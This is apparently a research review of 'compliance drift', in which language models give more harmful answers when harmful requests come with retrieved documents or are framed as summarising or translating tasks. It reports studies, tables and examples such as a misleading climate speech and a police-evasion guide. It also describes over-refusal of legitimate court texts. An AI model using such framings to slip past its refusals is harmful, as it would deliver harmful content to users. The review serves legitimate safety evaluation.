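# Task Framing and Loss of Refusal in Document-Grounded Prompts

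## Grounded prompts, refusal and how both are measured

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. The models refuse fairly reliably when a harmful question is the whole prompt, but less reliably when the same question comes with documents and an instruction to work from them. Compliance drift is the increase in harmful answers when someone adds material to the prompt without changing the model or the harmful request.

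An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) report a mild case in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to write a politician's speech misleading the public about issues such as climate change or healthcare. The model refused and offered to help with something else. They then placed five passages from English Wikipedia before the same request: one on a book about climate change denial, one on a French weather presenter who had attacked climate scientists, one on an Australian politician's policy positions, and two on how the public perceives climate change. None of the passages contained a misleading speech, but the model now wrote one, which told the audience that the science was not settled. It added a closing note that the speech was fictional. Many of the speech's points appear nowhere in the passages. Others seem to be reworked from them, since the passages explain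 why people deny climate change and some of those reasons appear in the speech as arguments for denying it.

So the documents supplied rather little of the harmful content. Something else about the longer prompt changed the model's behaviour.

### The parts of a grounded prompt

A document-grounded prompt supplies documents and asks the model to work from them. An and colleagues write the model's response to one as

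r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

where G is the model, i the instruction, D the documents, q the user's question and r the response. The symbol ⊕ stands for the template that joins the pieces into a single text. For a bare question the formula shrinks to r = G(i′ ⊕ q).

The grounded formula adds documents to the bare one, but it also changes the instruction, as the prime on i′ indicates. In these experiments, the bare version instructed the model to use only its own knowledge, the grounded version instructed it to "only use the following documents", and a third template allowed both. The wording is as similar as possible across the three, but an instruction to rely on documents requires documents to be present. A difference in r between the two formulas could therefore come from D or from the grounding instruction that introduces it.

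Documents can reach the prompt in several ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever takes the user's question, ranks a collection of texts by relevance and passes the top few to the model. An and colleagues used BM25, a standard ranking method based on matching words, to search 20,464,398 chunks of Wikipedia and kept the best five for each question. Most of the eleven models they studied gave more unsafe answers with retrieval than without. Companies build RAG systems because they reduce invented facts, keep answers current without retraining and let the model cite its sources. Users can also skip the retriever and paste in a document or a link. The instruction can ask for a summary or a translation instead of an answer to a question. Task framing means the kind of work requested in the prompt.

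### How models learn to refuse

Safety training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns language from a very large and varied body of text. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an earlier model family, describes three steps of safety training. Meta's team first fine-tuned the model on adversarial prompts paired with safe responses. They then trained a reward model, a second model that scores responses for safety, and used its scores in reinforcement learning. Finally, they generated safer responses by placing a safety reminder before the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those responses without the reminder, so that the model would behave as though it were still there.

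The resulting boundary between prompts a model answers and prompts it declines can depend heavily on phrasing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's older method as teaching a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent it infers from the prompt. In the paper's example, o3, which was trained this way, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics, neither of which involved documents. It answered the one worded as an engineering calculation and refused the one that began by asking how to light the material.

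Most of the requests that researchers use to teach and test refusal are short and blunt. To build HarmBench, a widely used test set, researchers condensed AI companies' usage policies into guidelines and then wrote requests that plainly break them, discarding any with a plausible innocent use. Such a request needs only a sentence. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the 400 direct requests it draws from HarmBench average about 18 tokens (words or pieces of words). A prompt with several retrieved documents usually has thousands of tokens.

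HarmBench is a test set, but Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LongSafety*, describe the common safety training sets as short too. To check whether short examples are enough, they mixed two of these sets with ordinary long-document training data and fine-tuned two open models on the mixture. Safety on long prompts improved only a little. It improved more with their own training set, whose examples average 40.9 thousand tokens. When they removed the long context from those examples but kept the same questions and responses, part of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the training data lacks examples of safe behaviour in long contexts, rather than safety examples in general. However, the test was multiple-choice, so it measured whether models could pick a safe answer, not whether they would write one.

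Some developers use more than short examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe exchanges in the context, and a test called DocQA, which uses risky questions about long documents.

### Two general reasons for failure

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and researchers still start from them.

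The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. This happens when the model should refuse a request but refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction, because training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions.

The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and act on some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest example was a request written in a text encoding. The models could read it, but their safety training had probably never included anything like it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same point and adds that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns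 in it.

Both ideas fit grounded prompts. "Answer from these documents" is a harmless instruction that the model cannot follow if it refuses, and a harmful question at the end of five encyclopedia passages does not look much like an 18-token request. An and colleagues suspect both that the model puts helpfulness ahead of safety when it has relevant material and that its safety training did not cover synthesising sources. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that retrieved text may shift the model from judging a request to synthesising information, or that the instruction to retrieve and answer may outweigh the safety instructions.

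The two reasons suggest different experiments. If refusal weakens because instructions conflict with safety, rewording the instruction should change the refusal rate even when the documents stay the same. If it weakens because the input is unfamiliar, adding documents of almost any kind should have that effect. These experiments can't fully separate the two reasons, because a grounding instruction may also be unlike the inputs used in safety training.

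### Learning from examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The change lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. If a user writes three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence alone, a capable model will supply the French without being asked to translate. Each example request with its response is called a demonstration, or shot. Many-shot jailbreaking uses harmful demonstrations, and in some experiments it takes hundreds of them. The tests for Llama 3 included this attack, using an invented chat history full of unsafe requests and unsafe replies, followed by an unrelated final request, to see whether the pattern carried over.

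An encyclopedia passage contains no request and no assistant complying with one, so it is not a demonstration in this sense. In-context learning is therefore a less obvious explanation for the climate speech than for a prompt full of bad examples, though it could still contribute if a model picks up subject or tone from the passage.

### What the studies count

Four kinds of outcome appear in this research, and they can move separately.

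The simplest measure is refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines. A model that declines everything would score perfectly, so refusal rate needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, which is how often the model declines harmless requests. Refusal rate also treats all non-refusals alike, which has become a bigger problem as training methods have changed. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the comply-or-refuse rule with what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The reward for a response is r = h · s, where r now stands for reward, h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can get a substantial reward, but a refusal count would record it as a failure to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift across the field, from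 bare refusals towards safe and informative responses.

The second measure is the share of responses that a safety judge, usually another language model, labels unsafe. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which agreed with a different judge on 85% of responses. This shows that the two judges are consistent, but it is weaker evidence that either is right. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used three judges and counted a response as unsafe when at least two flagged it. Agreement between judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.66 for one pair and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two. On questions about fraud, one judge flagged 0.2% of responses while the others flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. The broad trends across conditions held when the judge changed, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than the absolute percentages,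 and much more reliable than comparisons of percentages across studies.

Some studies grade harm on a scale. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), 1 means a safe refusal and 5 means full compliance with the harmful request. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also scores responses from 1 to 5, but then labels those scoring 3 or above as harmful and the rest as not harmful. These labels matched a human annotator's in 86% of 400 cases. Yu and colleagues reverse the scale, so 5 is the safest. Their results also show why it helps to report a refusal rate alongside a safety score. On one set of harmful prompts, giving a small Llama model access to Wikipedia clearly lowered its refusal rate, from 98% to 86%, but its average safety score only fell from 4.96 to 4.81, which is within the margin of error. The model probably gave harmless answers to at least some of the prompts it no longer refused.

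Accuracy, the newest of the four measures, is whether the response conveyed the harmful information correctly. Wei and colleagues had ignored quality and counted any on-topic response as a failure of refusal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser instead compared each response with a reference answer from Wikipedia. Accuracy was higher than judged harm. Some accurate responses described historical events or nonviolent crimes, which the judges tended not to judge harmful, and others gave the details after a disclaimer about educational use.

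### Refusal and inability

A count of refusals to grounded prompts can mix responses that object to harm with responses that only report that the documents lack the answer. Bare questions mostly avoid this problem. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's letters and reseal them unnoticed, and the prompt supplies three articles about roses. One model replies that it will not help anyone read another person's mail. A second replies that the articles do not cover the question. If each model declined 95 out of 100 such questions, a plain count would give both a refusal rate of 95%. If the articles contained the answers instead, the first model might still decline, but the second would no longer have the reason it gave for declining.

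In the sense that matters for safety, a model refuses only when it objects to harm, not when it is unable to answer. The literature uses "refusal" for both. *RefusalBench* (2025) uses it for declining when the supplied information is insufficient or unreliable, and *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tells its judge to count a response as a refusal when the model states that it cannot answer from the context. Under these definitions, a system that refuses more can be better, and the questions it refuses may be entirely harmless.

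The confusion has already produced a misleading result. In An and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemma-7B looked unusually safe, giving few unsafe answers with or without documents. But it also declined to answer 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, while no other model declined more than 4.7%. Gemma looked safe because it was poor at finding answers in its sources.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser deal with the problem by sorting refusals by their stated reason. Their automatic sorter agreed with human readers about 85% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved responses that contained an apology for lacking the documents, followed by an answer from general knowledge. The human readers did not count these as refusals.

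### The candidate explanations

Several parts of a grounded prompt could be responsible for compliance drift, and each suggests its own comparison.

- The named task: a model may refuse to explain something harmful and yet agree to summarise a page about it. *Before Retrieval Begins* keeps the web address fixed and changes only the request.
- The grounding instruction: being told to answer from sources may weigh against refusing. The test is to reword or remove that sentence while the documents stay put.
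- The presence of the answer: with the harmful information already in the context, the model only has to copy it out. *RAG-Safety-Bench* compares documents that contain the answer with documents on the same topic that do not.
- The relevance of the documents: text on the subject may draw out what the model already knows, as it seems to have done with the climate speech.
- Learning from examples: demonstrations of compliance may set a pattern that the model continues.
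- Length alone: any long context may carry the model away from the short prompts of its safety training. If so, articles about roses should do as much damage as articles about the subject of the question.

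## How refusal depends on the task a prompt names

Suppose a user pastes a burglary manual into a chat and asks for a three-sentence summary. Only the manual is objectionable, since asking for a summary is an ordinary request. A model could refuse because of the task requested (task-level refusal) or because of what the supplied text contains (content-level refusal). Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, argue that developers have mostly taught models task-level refusal. A model trained this way learns to recognise harmful questions, and a request for a summary does not look like one even when the text to be summarised is harmful.

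Taken literally, the claim means that a model will summarise any text, and some lightly trained models nearly do. A weaker version holds for other models, whose refusal rate changes when the prompt names a different task for the same text. Researchers disagree about which tasks models refuse less often.

### Summarising and translating in Llama 2

Fu, Li and colleagues ran an early test in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (2024, first posted in December 2023). To collect texts that a safety-trained model would tend to refuse to handle, they used an automated attack to make two open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B, answer a standard set of 520 harmful requests. They varied the attack to get more answers and filtered out the poor ones, which left 6,985 texts.

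They paired each text with eight prompts. Seven named a task: summarise the text, translate it from English into Chinese, answer a question about it, classify its sentiment, classify its topic, restore its capital letters, or write its next sentence. The eighth prompt was the text alone. They counted a text as processed if the response contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize".

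Llama 2 7B summarised 26.0% of the texts and translated 7.7%. Its rates for the other tasks ranged from 18.9% for sentiment to 8.7% for the next-sentence task. When the prompt named no task, the rate was 11.6%. The 13B model summarised 28.5% and translated 10.5%. Averaging over five wordings of each task gave a similar pattern, so the gap does not depend on a single wording.

Even so, Llama 2 7B refused to summarise about three-quarters of the texts, and it refused more often when the texts were more toxic. It summarised 39.0% of the 1,000 texts that a toxicity classifier scored lowest, but only 17.4% of the 1,000 that scored highest. The model was still responding to the content, and the named task changed how much objectionable content it would accept.

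Fu and colleagues suspect that refusal depends on the task because developers teach models to be useful at summarising and translating but concentrate safety training on short questions. This imbalance would be a version of mismatched generalisation. Chu and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they read 500 samples from a large public dataset for safety training and saw nothing resembling a translation task. A comparison of text lengths also fits. When Fu's team tested long, short and randomly chosen harmful texts from another dataset, Llama 2 processed the long ones most often in six of the eight conditions.

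Fu, Xiao and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a follow-up, *Cross-Task Defense* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus some refusals to summarise harmful documents, then tested it on four other tasks. The model processed 93.5% of harmful documents on those tasks when trained with ten refusals, and 38.0% when trained with 500. So models can learn to refuse based on content from fairly few examples, and what they learn on one task partly transfers to others. The older Llama 1 learned to refuse too broadly and also rejected most ordinary news articles.

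Missing safety examples could explain why a model handles either task more readily than it answers a harmful question. But they don't explain why Llama 2 refused one task so much more often than the other, since translation is as standard a part of training for usefulness as summarisation.

### Earlier tasks in the same conversation

Fu and colleagues also found that after carrying out a weakly guarded task, a model is more likely to carry out a strictly guarded one. The effect was about the same size whether the text in the first task was harmful or harmless. They interpret this as inertia, meaning that a model that has started to comply continues without assessing the new text.

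Refusal can carry over in the same way. Llama 2 7B usually refused requests to translate. After such a request, it answered questions about 18.4% of the texts in one subset, compared with 30.4% when the question came first.

This matters for their result on Google's Gemini Pro, which they offer as evidence that the gap extends beyond Llama 2. When they put all 100 texts through one long chat session, Gemini summarised 28 and translated only 4. When they opened a new chat for each text, it summarised 42 and translated 39, so the gap nearly disappeared. In the long session, early refusals to translate may have stayed in the context and encouraged later ones.

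The evidence for the large difference between summarising and translating comes mainly from two sizes of Llama 2, plus a few examples the team tried by hand on GPT-4. Three other open models, including Vicuna-7B, processed nearly everything under every task, and the team left them out of the comparison.

### Nine tasks and nine models

Chu and colleagues ran a broader test with newer models. They had an uncensored model write answers to harmful questions in ten categories, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. They kept the 1,357 answers flagged as harmful by OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for content that breaks OpenAI's policies. These texts average about 311 tokens.

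They then combined every text with nine tasks that are harmless in themselves, which produced 12,213 responses from each model. The tasks form three groups, based on how much the response should rely on the supplied text. Translating, polishing and summarising rely on it almost entirely. Extending it, writing a story from it and explaining it also draw on the model's own knowledge. The last three tasks rely mostly on that knowledge: writing posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style, writing such posts on the text's topic, and suggesting how to spread the text's points to the public.

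The Moderation API also judged the responses. On a sample of 600 it agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time. From its labels the team computed two measures of harm:

- The harmful response rate for a task is h/t, where t is the number of texts and h is the number of texts for which the model's response was harmful. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The harmful response number for a text is how many of the nine tasks led to a harmful response, from 0 to 9. A model's score is the average over all the texts.

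They also used a small Mistral model to score how closely each harmful response followed the supplied text, from 1 (not at all) to 5. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| Task | Reliance on supplied text | Harmful response rate | Groundedness of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | extensive | 0.512 | 4.94 |
| Summarisation | extensive | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Explanation | moderate | 0.352 | 4.94 |
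| Story writing | moderate | 0.325 | 4.75 |
| Polishing | extensive | 0.319 | 4.94 |
| Extension | moderate | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Dissemination | limited | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Posts in the text's style | limited | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Posts on the text's topic | limited | 0.071 | 3.19 |

The models differed even more than the tasks did.

| Model | Harmful responses per text, out of nine tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 |
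| Qwen3 | 3.942 |
| Vicuna | 3.868 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 3.498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 |
| Gemma | 1.061 |
| Llama 2 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 | 0.178 |

A model's average harmful response number should be nine times its average rate across tasks. This holds for Qwen3 (9 × 0.438 = 3.942). For Llama 3, the reported average rate of 0.043 would give 0.387, more than double the 0.178 in the table. One of the two reported figures must be wrong, although Llama 3 is lowest on both measures.

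Newer models were not reliably stricter. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on more tasks than GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini-3-Pro on more than either.

The type of content also mattered. Texts with graphic violence led to an average of 4.813 harmful responses out of nine, and hate texts to 0.883. Some of that difference may come from the classifier, which has a separate threshold for each category. But a fivefold difference under identical instructions is hard to explain if the models respond only to the request. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that content can trigger refusal even when the task would reduce the harm. Nine models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of requests to rewrite hateful or toxic comments without the toxicity, depending on the model and the dataset.

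### Length, position and proportion

Chu and colleagues varied the supplied text while keeping the task fixed to see what makes a model react to harmful content. They tested six of the older models on 94 texts from the hate category, mostly with the translation task. Human annotators labelled the responses because automatic classifiers were unreliable on the altered texts.

Length alone had little effect. The team lengthened a text by repeating it, and for four of the models the harmful response rate hardly changed or fell slightly. It rose by up to 0.078 for Llama 2 and 0.211 for Llama 3 as the input approached the maximum length they could handle in the test. Repetition keeps the meaning constant, which is useful for an experiment, but a prompt that repeats one paragraph many times is not much like a long document.

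The proportion of harmful text mattered more. The team built inputs from ten segments of about 100 tokens each and varied how many were harmful. When the harmful share dropped from 100% to 10%, the rate rose by 0.489 for Gemma, 0.344 for Llama 2, 0.322 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.289 for Llama 3. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo barely changed because it rarely refused at any proportion.

The position of the harmful segment also affected the rate. With one harmful segment among five, Llama 3's rate peaked at 0.800 when that segment was in the middle, and Llama 2's peaked at 0.511 when it was fourth. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo had their lowest rates when it came last. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced less harmful output when it was in the middle because they tended to skip that part of the text when translating.

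Variety had the opposite effect from dilution. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 0.30 lower with five different harmful segments than with five copies of the same one.

These results suggest that most of these models can refuse a text because of its content, but that whether they do depends on how conspicuous the harmful content is. The clearest case is Llama 3, which gave almost no harmful responses to hate texts in the main test but usually translated a short hateful segment placed between harmless ones. Most of the six models also refused far more often when the prompt told them to check the text first, which shows that they could recognise the harmful content.

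In the last comparison, the team asked for posts about a fictional character, based either on the supplied text alone or on the text and the model's own knowledge. Restricting the models to the text raised the harmful response rate by 0.319 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.234 for Vicuna, 0.128 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.085 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave no harmful responses either way. Chu and colleagues conclude that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from the user. Another possible explanation is that a model restricted to a hateful text has little else to put in the post. The harmful responses did follow the text more closely under the restriction, with GPT-4 Turbo's groundedness at 4.96, against 3.61 without it.

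### Why the studies disagree about translation

Llama 2 refused translation more than any other task in Fu and colleagues' main test, but translation produced the most harmful responses in Chu and colleagues' test. Both tests used English-to-Chinese translation, so the choice of languages can't explain the difference.

The most likely reason is that Fu's team counted responses without a refusal phrase, while Chu's team counted responses with harmful content. A model that never refused would process 100% of texts under every task, so every task would score the same by Fu's measure. Translation would still score worst by Chu's measure, because a translation keeps everything in the original, while a summary leaves things out and a new post may contain none of it. Qwen3's results look much like this. Its responses were harmful for 95.6% of texts when it translated, 74.0% when it summarised, 41.6%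 when it polished and 0.4% when it wrote posts on the topic. Models that rarely refuse produce most of the harmful responses in the averages, so the ranking of tasks may largely reflect how much of the text each one reproduces.

A result from Fu and colleagues conflicts with this. When they scored how harmful the outputs were, summaries and translations scored among the highest. But they gave their scoring model the original harmful request along with each output, which could have raised the scores of mild summaries.

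The choice of models also contributes. Llama 2 was cautious in both studies, but Gemini Pro treated the two tasks nearly alike when each text had its own chat. Reluctance to translate may therefore be peculiar to Llama 2. It might also be partly inability. The model's Chinese was poor (the translations Fu's team printed are full of leftover English words), and a list of stock phrases cannot distinguish inability from refusal. Inability is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the same model translated several times as many texts after it had performed another task on them.

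The texts also differed. Fu's came from attacks on safety-trained models, while Chu's were shorter and covered more categories. Each group used the same texts for all its tasks, so a difference in texts could reverse the ranking only if some kinds of harmful text made models especially likely to refuse translation. Fu's results do not suggest this. Llama 2 7B translated a smaller share of texts than it summarised among both the most toxic (2.3% against 17.4%) and the least toxic (19.0% against 39.0%). The gap was just as clear (7.7% against 34.4%) for texts written by a model without safety training, a source closer to the one Chu's team used.

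Changes in training since Llama 2 could have made models more permissive about translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that Llama 3 refused some requests to translate toxic text, and that a version fine-tuned for translation refused fewer of them in every language tested. OpenAI's move from outright refusals to safe-completions might have had a similar effect on GPT-5.2, but Chu's comparison of finished models cannot isolate the effect of one training method.

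*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check, because it measured refusal directly and varied the task while keeping the texts the same. The study used 100 passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, most of them about sexual offences, each in German, French, Italian and English. The researchers asked five open models to summarise and translate each passage. Three language models then judged whether each response declined on grounds of content or ethics, and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

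OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the requests to summarise and 7.0% of the requests to translate. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.2% and 6.4%. The other three models refused 0.2% or less of either. Both GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.3 70B refused to summarise more often than they refused to translate, the reverse of Llama 2.

Llama 3.3's refusal rate varied more with the language than with the task. It refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German, so a ranking of tasks based on one pair of languages may not hold for another. The passages were also legitimate court documents, which makes these refusals over-refusals, and the ranking might differ for a text that gives harmful instructions. Still, the ranking depends on the model in the three studies, so they give no reason to call either summarisation or translation the weakly guarded task in general.

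### Harmful output without an overridden refusal

A faithful translation of a harmful text is also harmful. The Moderation API had flagged all 1,357 of Chu and colleagues' texts before the experiment, and it was then used to evaluate the responses. A model that translated every text accurately should therefore score close to 1 without adding any harmful content. The average of 0.512 shows that a lot of harmful content passed from the texts into the responses, but it does not by itself show that an instruction-following mode overrode a refusal.

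The same translation could have at least two other causes. The model may not have registered that the text was harmful, or it may have registered this and treated translating as acceptable, as a court's translator would. Researchers do not agree on whether translating such text is a mistake. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) classifies a refusal to translate a harmful question as the error.

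Low rates are also ambiguous, because a model gets the same score for writing a harmless post about the invented ethnic group as for refusing to write one. The low rates for tasks that rely on the model's own knowledge could come from either.

The experiments on proportion are more informative about refusal. Models produced the harmful segment more often when it was a small part of the input. Any faithful translation would include that segment, with or without harmless segments around it, so copying alone cannot explain the difference, and the models must have become less likely to refuse. But those experiments held the task fixed, so they show how models react to the text, not how much the word "translate" affects refusal.

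Fu and colleagues tested a condition with the text alone, which is the closest baseline for measuring the effect of naming a task. Llama 2 7B's processing rate was 11.6% with the text alone, 26.0% with a request to summarise it, and 7.7% with a request to translate it. Naming a harmless task can evidently make this model either more or less likely to process the text. The baseline is imperfect because it is unclear what complying would mean when there is no instruction.

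Copying cannot explain one result from Gemini-3-Pro. When Chu and colleagues asked it for posts about the invented ethnic group in the style of the supplied text, 41.4% of its responses were harmful, with an average groundedness of only 1.78 out of 5, so the model was mostly composing new harmful material. But the prompt included an instruction to follow the tone of the text completely, and when that text is hateful, asking for posts about an ethnic group in the same tone is hard to call a harmless task.

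## What happens when a model is told to answer from retrieved documents

In the summarising and translating experiments, an ordinary request came with harmful text. With retrieval, the harm usually comes from the user's question instead, and the documents the system supplies are mostly harmless. An and colleagues, who obtained the misleading climate speech, measured how often models give unsafe answers in this situation and looked for the cause.

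### Eleven models with and without documents

The study used 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets, covering 16 categories of risk. Each of the eleven models received every question without documents, then with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to answer only from them, and then with the same paragraphs and permission to use its own knowledge as well.

Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with documents. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers without documents and under the documents-only instruction. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the share of questions in each case (94.7% and 5.3%).

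| Model | No documents | All documents harmless | At least one harmful document | All questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 13.7 |
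| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |

The three exceptions are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma and Zephyr. Claude's refusal rate barely changed. Zephyr, a version of Mistral with its alignment removed, already refused few requests.

The safety ranking of models stays broadly the same when documents are added, and An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably also be the safest with them. But among the best models, the ranking without documents is a poor guide to the ranking with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B each gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents. With documents, the rates were 1.0%, 8.8% and 9.2%, respectively.

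Llama-3-8B also gave unsafe answers in more categories of harm when it had documents, going from seven of the 16 categories to all 16. Without documents, its unsafe answers were mainly unlicensed legal advice, malware and personal financial advice. Misinformation, adult content and political campaigning clearly increased when documents were added. Other models given the same documents became riskier in different categories, so the documents can't be the whole explanation.

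Gemma's rate fell slightly, but it had looked safe because it was poor at finding answers in its sources. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, its accuracy was 42.5%, while every other model reached at least 63.6%. Gemma probably had even more trouble with the harmful questions, because most of them came with documents that did not contain the answer.

### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

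Wikipedia contains some harmful information, which the models may have copied. To check, An and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B judge whether the documents contained an unsafe answer to the question. They counted a document as harmful only if both flagged it and a manual review confirmed it. Just 5.3% of the sets of five documents included a harmful one. Most of these concerned malware, where an article on a famous virus can help answer a request to write a new one.

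For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers breaks down as follows:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

The first term, the contribution from harmless document sets, makes up about 82% of the total. A harmful document made an unsafe answer four times as likely, but harmful documents were so rare that they account for little of the increase. If the rate of unsafe answers had been 7.9% for every question, as it was with harmless document sets, the total would have fallen by only 1.3 percentage points.

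The gap between 7.9% and 31.5% may overstate the effect of harmful documents, because the two figures come from different sets of questions. Malware was already one of Llama-3-8B's weak areas without any documents, and malware questions were the most likely to retrieve harmful text.

The labels could also be wrong in the other direction, with harmful documents labelled harmless. This error is more likely than the reverse, because the labelling required two judges to agree that a document was harmful and then removed false alarms. But the error would have to be very large for copying to explain the results. If truly harmless documents had no effect, leaving the model at 0.3%, and missed harmful ones raised it to 31.5%, about 24% of the sets labelled harmless would have to be harmful to produce the observed 7.9%. That seems unlikely, especially as the researchers also checked a sample by hand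 and found the labelling effective.

### What the models take from the documents

An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents. They noticed that the model sometimes repurposed a harmless fact, and that it also added material from its own knowledge more often than its instruction allowed.

In one example, Llama-3-8B refused to write a guide to evading the police in a high-speed car chase when it had no documents. For the same request, the retriever returned a history of car chases, a general article on them, a passage about Spitfire pilots evading German fighters, a legal discussion of police tactics, and a biography of a fugitive bank robber. With these in the prompt, the model wrote the guide.

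Only one point in the model's answer came from the documents. The history mentioned that police attach GPS trackers to fleeing cars so they can call off the chase. The model turned this into advice telling the driver to use these trackers to escape, which makes no sense. The rest was mostly generic advice about planning and driving, along with a suggestion to surrender and several reminders that evading the police is illegal.

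The model stopped refusing, but the guide it wrote would not be much help to a criminal. A judge that labels answers only safe or unsafe can't distinguish such a guide from a competent one, so the 9.2% may include both. An and colleagues don't report how often each behaviour occurred, so it is unclear whether repurposing is common.

### Whether the word "only" matters

Unsafe rates were nearly the same whether the instruction confined the model to the documents or also allowed it to use its own knowledge. This gives little support to the plausible idea that telling a model to use only the documents weakens refusal by making it treat the task as extraction. The word "only" appeared in all three instructions, including the one without documents.

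The documents-only instruction should have made the models safer if they had followed it literally, because nearly 95% of the document sets contained no harmful answer. A model using only those documents would usually have had to report that it could not answer.

Models told to answer from retrieved documents did not always do so in a test with harmless questions. An and colleagues selected 445 questions whose answers appeared in the retrieved paragraphs, then replaced those paragraphs with five random ones. A model that relied only on its documents should get almost nothing right. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly and Llama-2-70B 21.1%. The two Mistral models scored about 12%, GPT-4o 2.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9% and Llama-3-8B 0.3%.

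This weakens the comparison between the two instructions. Some models followed "only the documents" so loosely that it may have been much the same instruction as "both" for them, in which case the change in wording would have little effect on their refusals. The comparison is more informative for models such as Llama-3-8B, which followed the restriction in the harmless test.

A general tendency to ignore the restriction doesn't explain which models became unsafe either. Llama-2-70B often ignored it, yet its unsafe rate rose by less than three points. Llama-3-8B almost never ignored it in the harmless test, but its unsafe rate rose by almost nine points, and it filled the car-chase guide with its own knowledge. Llama-3-8B may have behaved differently there because the articles on car chases were at least about the subject, while the random paragraphs in the harmless test gave it nothing to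 build on.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the instruction to use them, because no condition included documents without that instruction.

Later studies have the same gap. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave the same documents-only instruction in all their document conditions, and the prompts in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* always asked for a response based on the supplied content. Both studies show that the instruction alone is not enough to increase harm. With the same wording and irrelevant documents, harm was no higher than without documents, although in the first study this was partly because models responded that they lacked the information. If the instruction contributes to harm, it seems to do so only when the documents are relevant.

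### One document or several

Researchers can also keep the instruction the same and vary the number of documents. An and colleagues found that even a single paragraph noticeably changed a model's behaviour, and that models tended to become less safe as the number of paragraphs increased, though almost all of the paragraphs were harmless.

Yu and colleagues also found that a single document produced most of the fall in refusals and safety scores. They built several agents on Llama 3.2 3B that could search Wikipedia. One made a single search and received one document. Another made four searches and received ten documents each time, and its refusals and safety scores were only slightly lower. The researchers concluded that the presence of retrieved text matters more than the amount.

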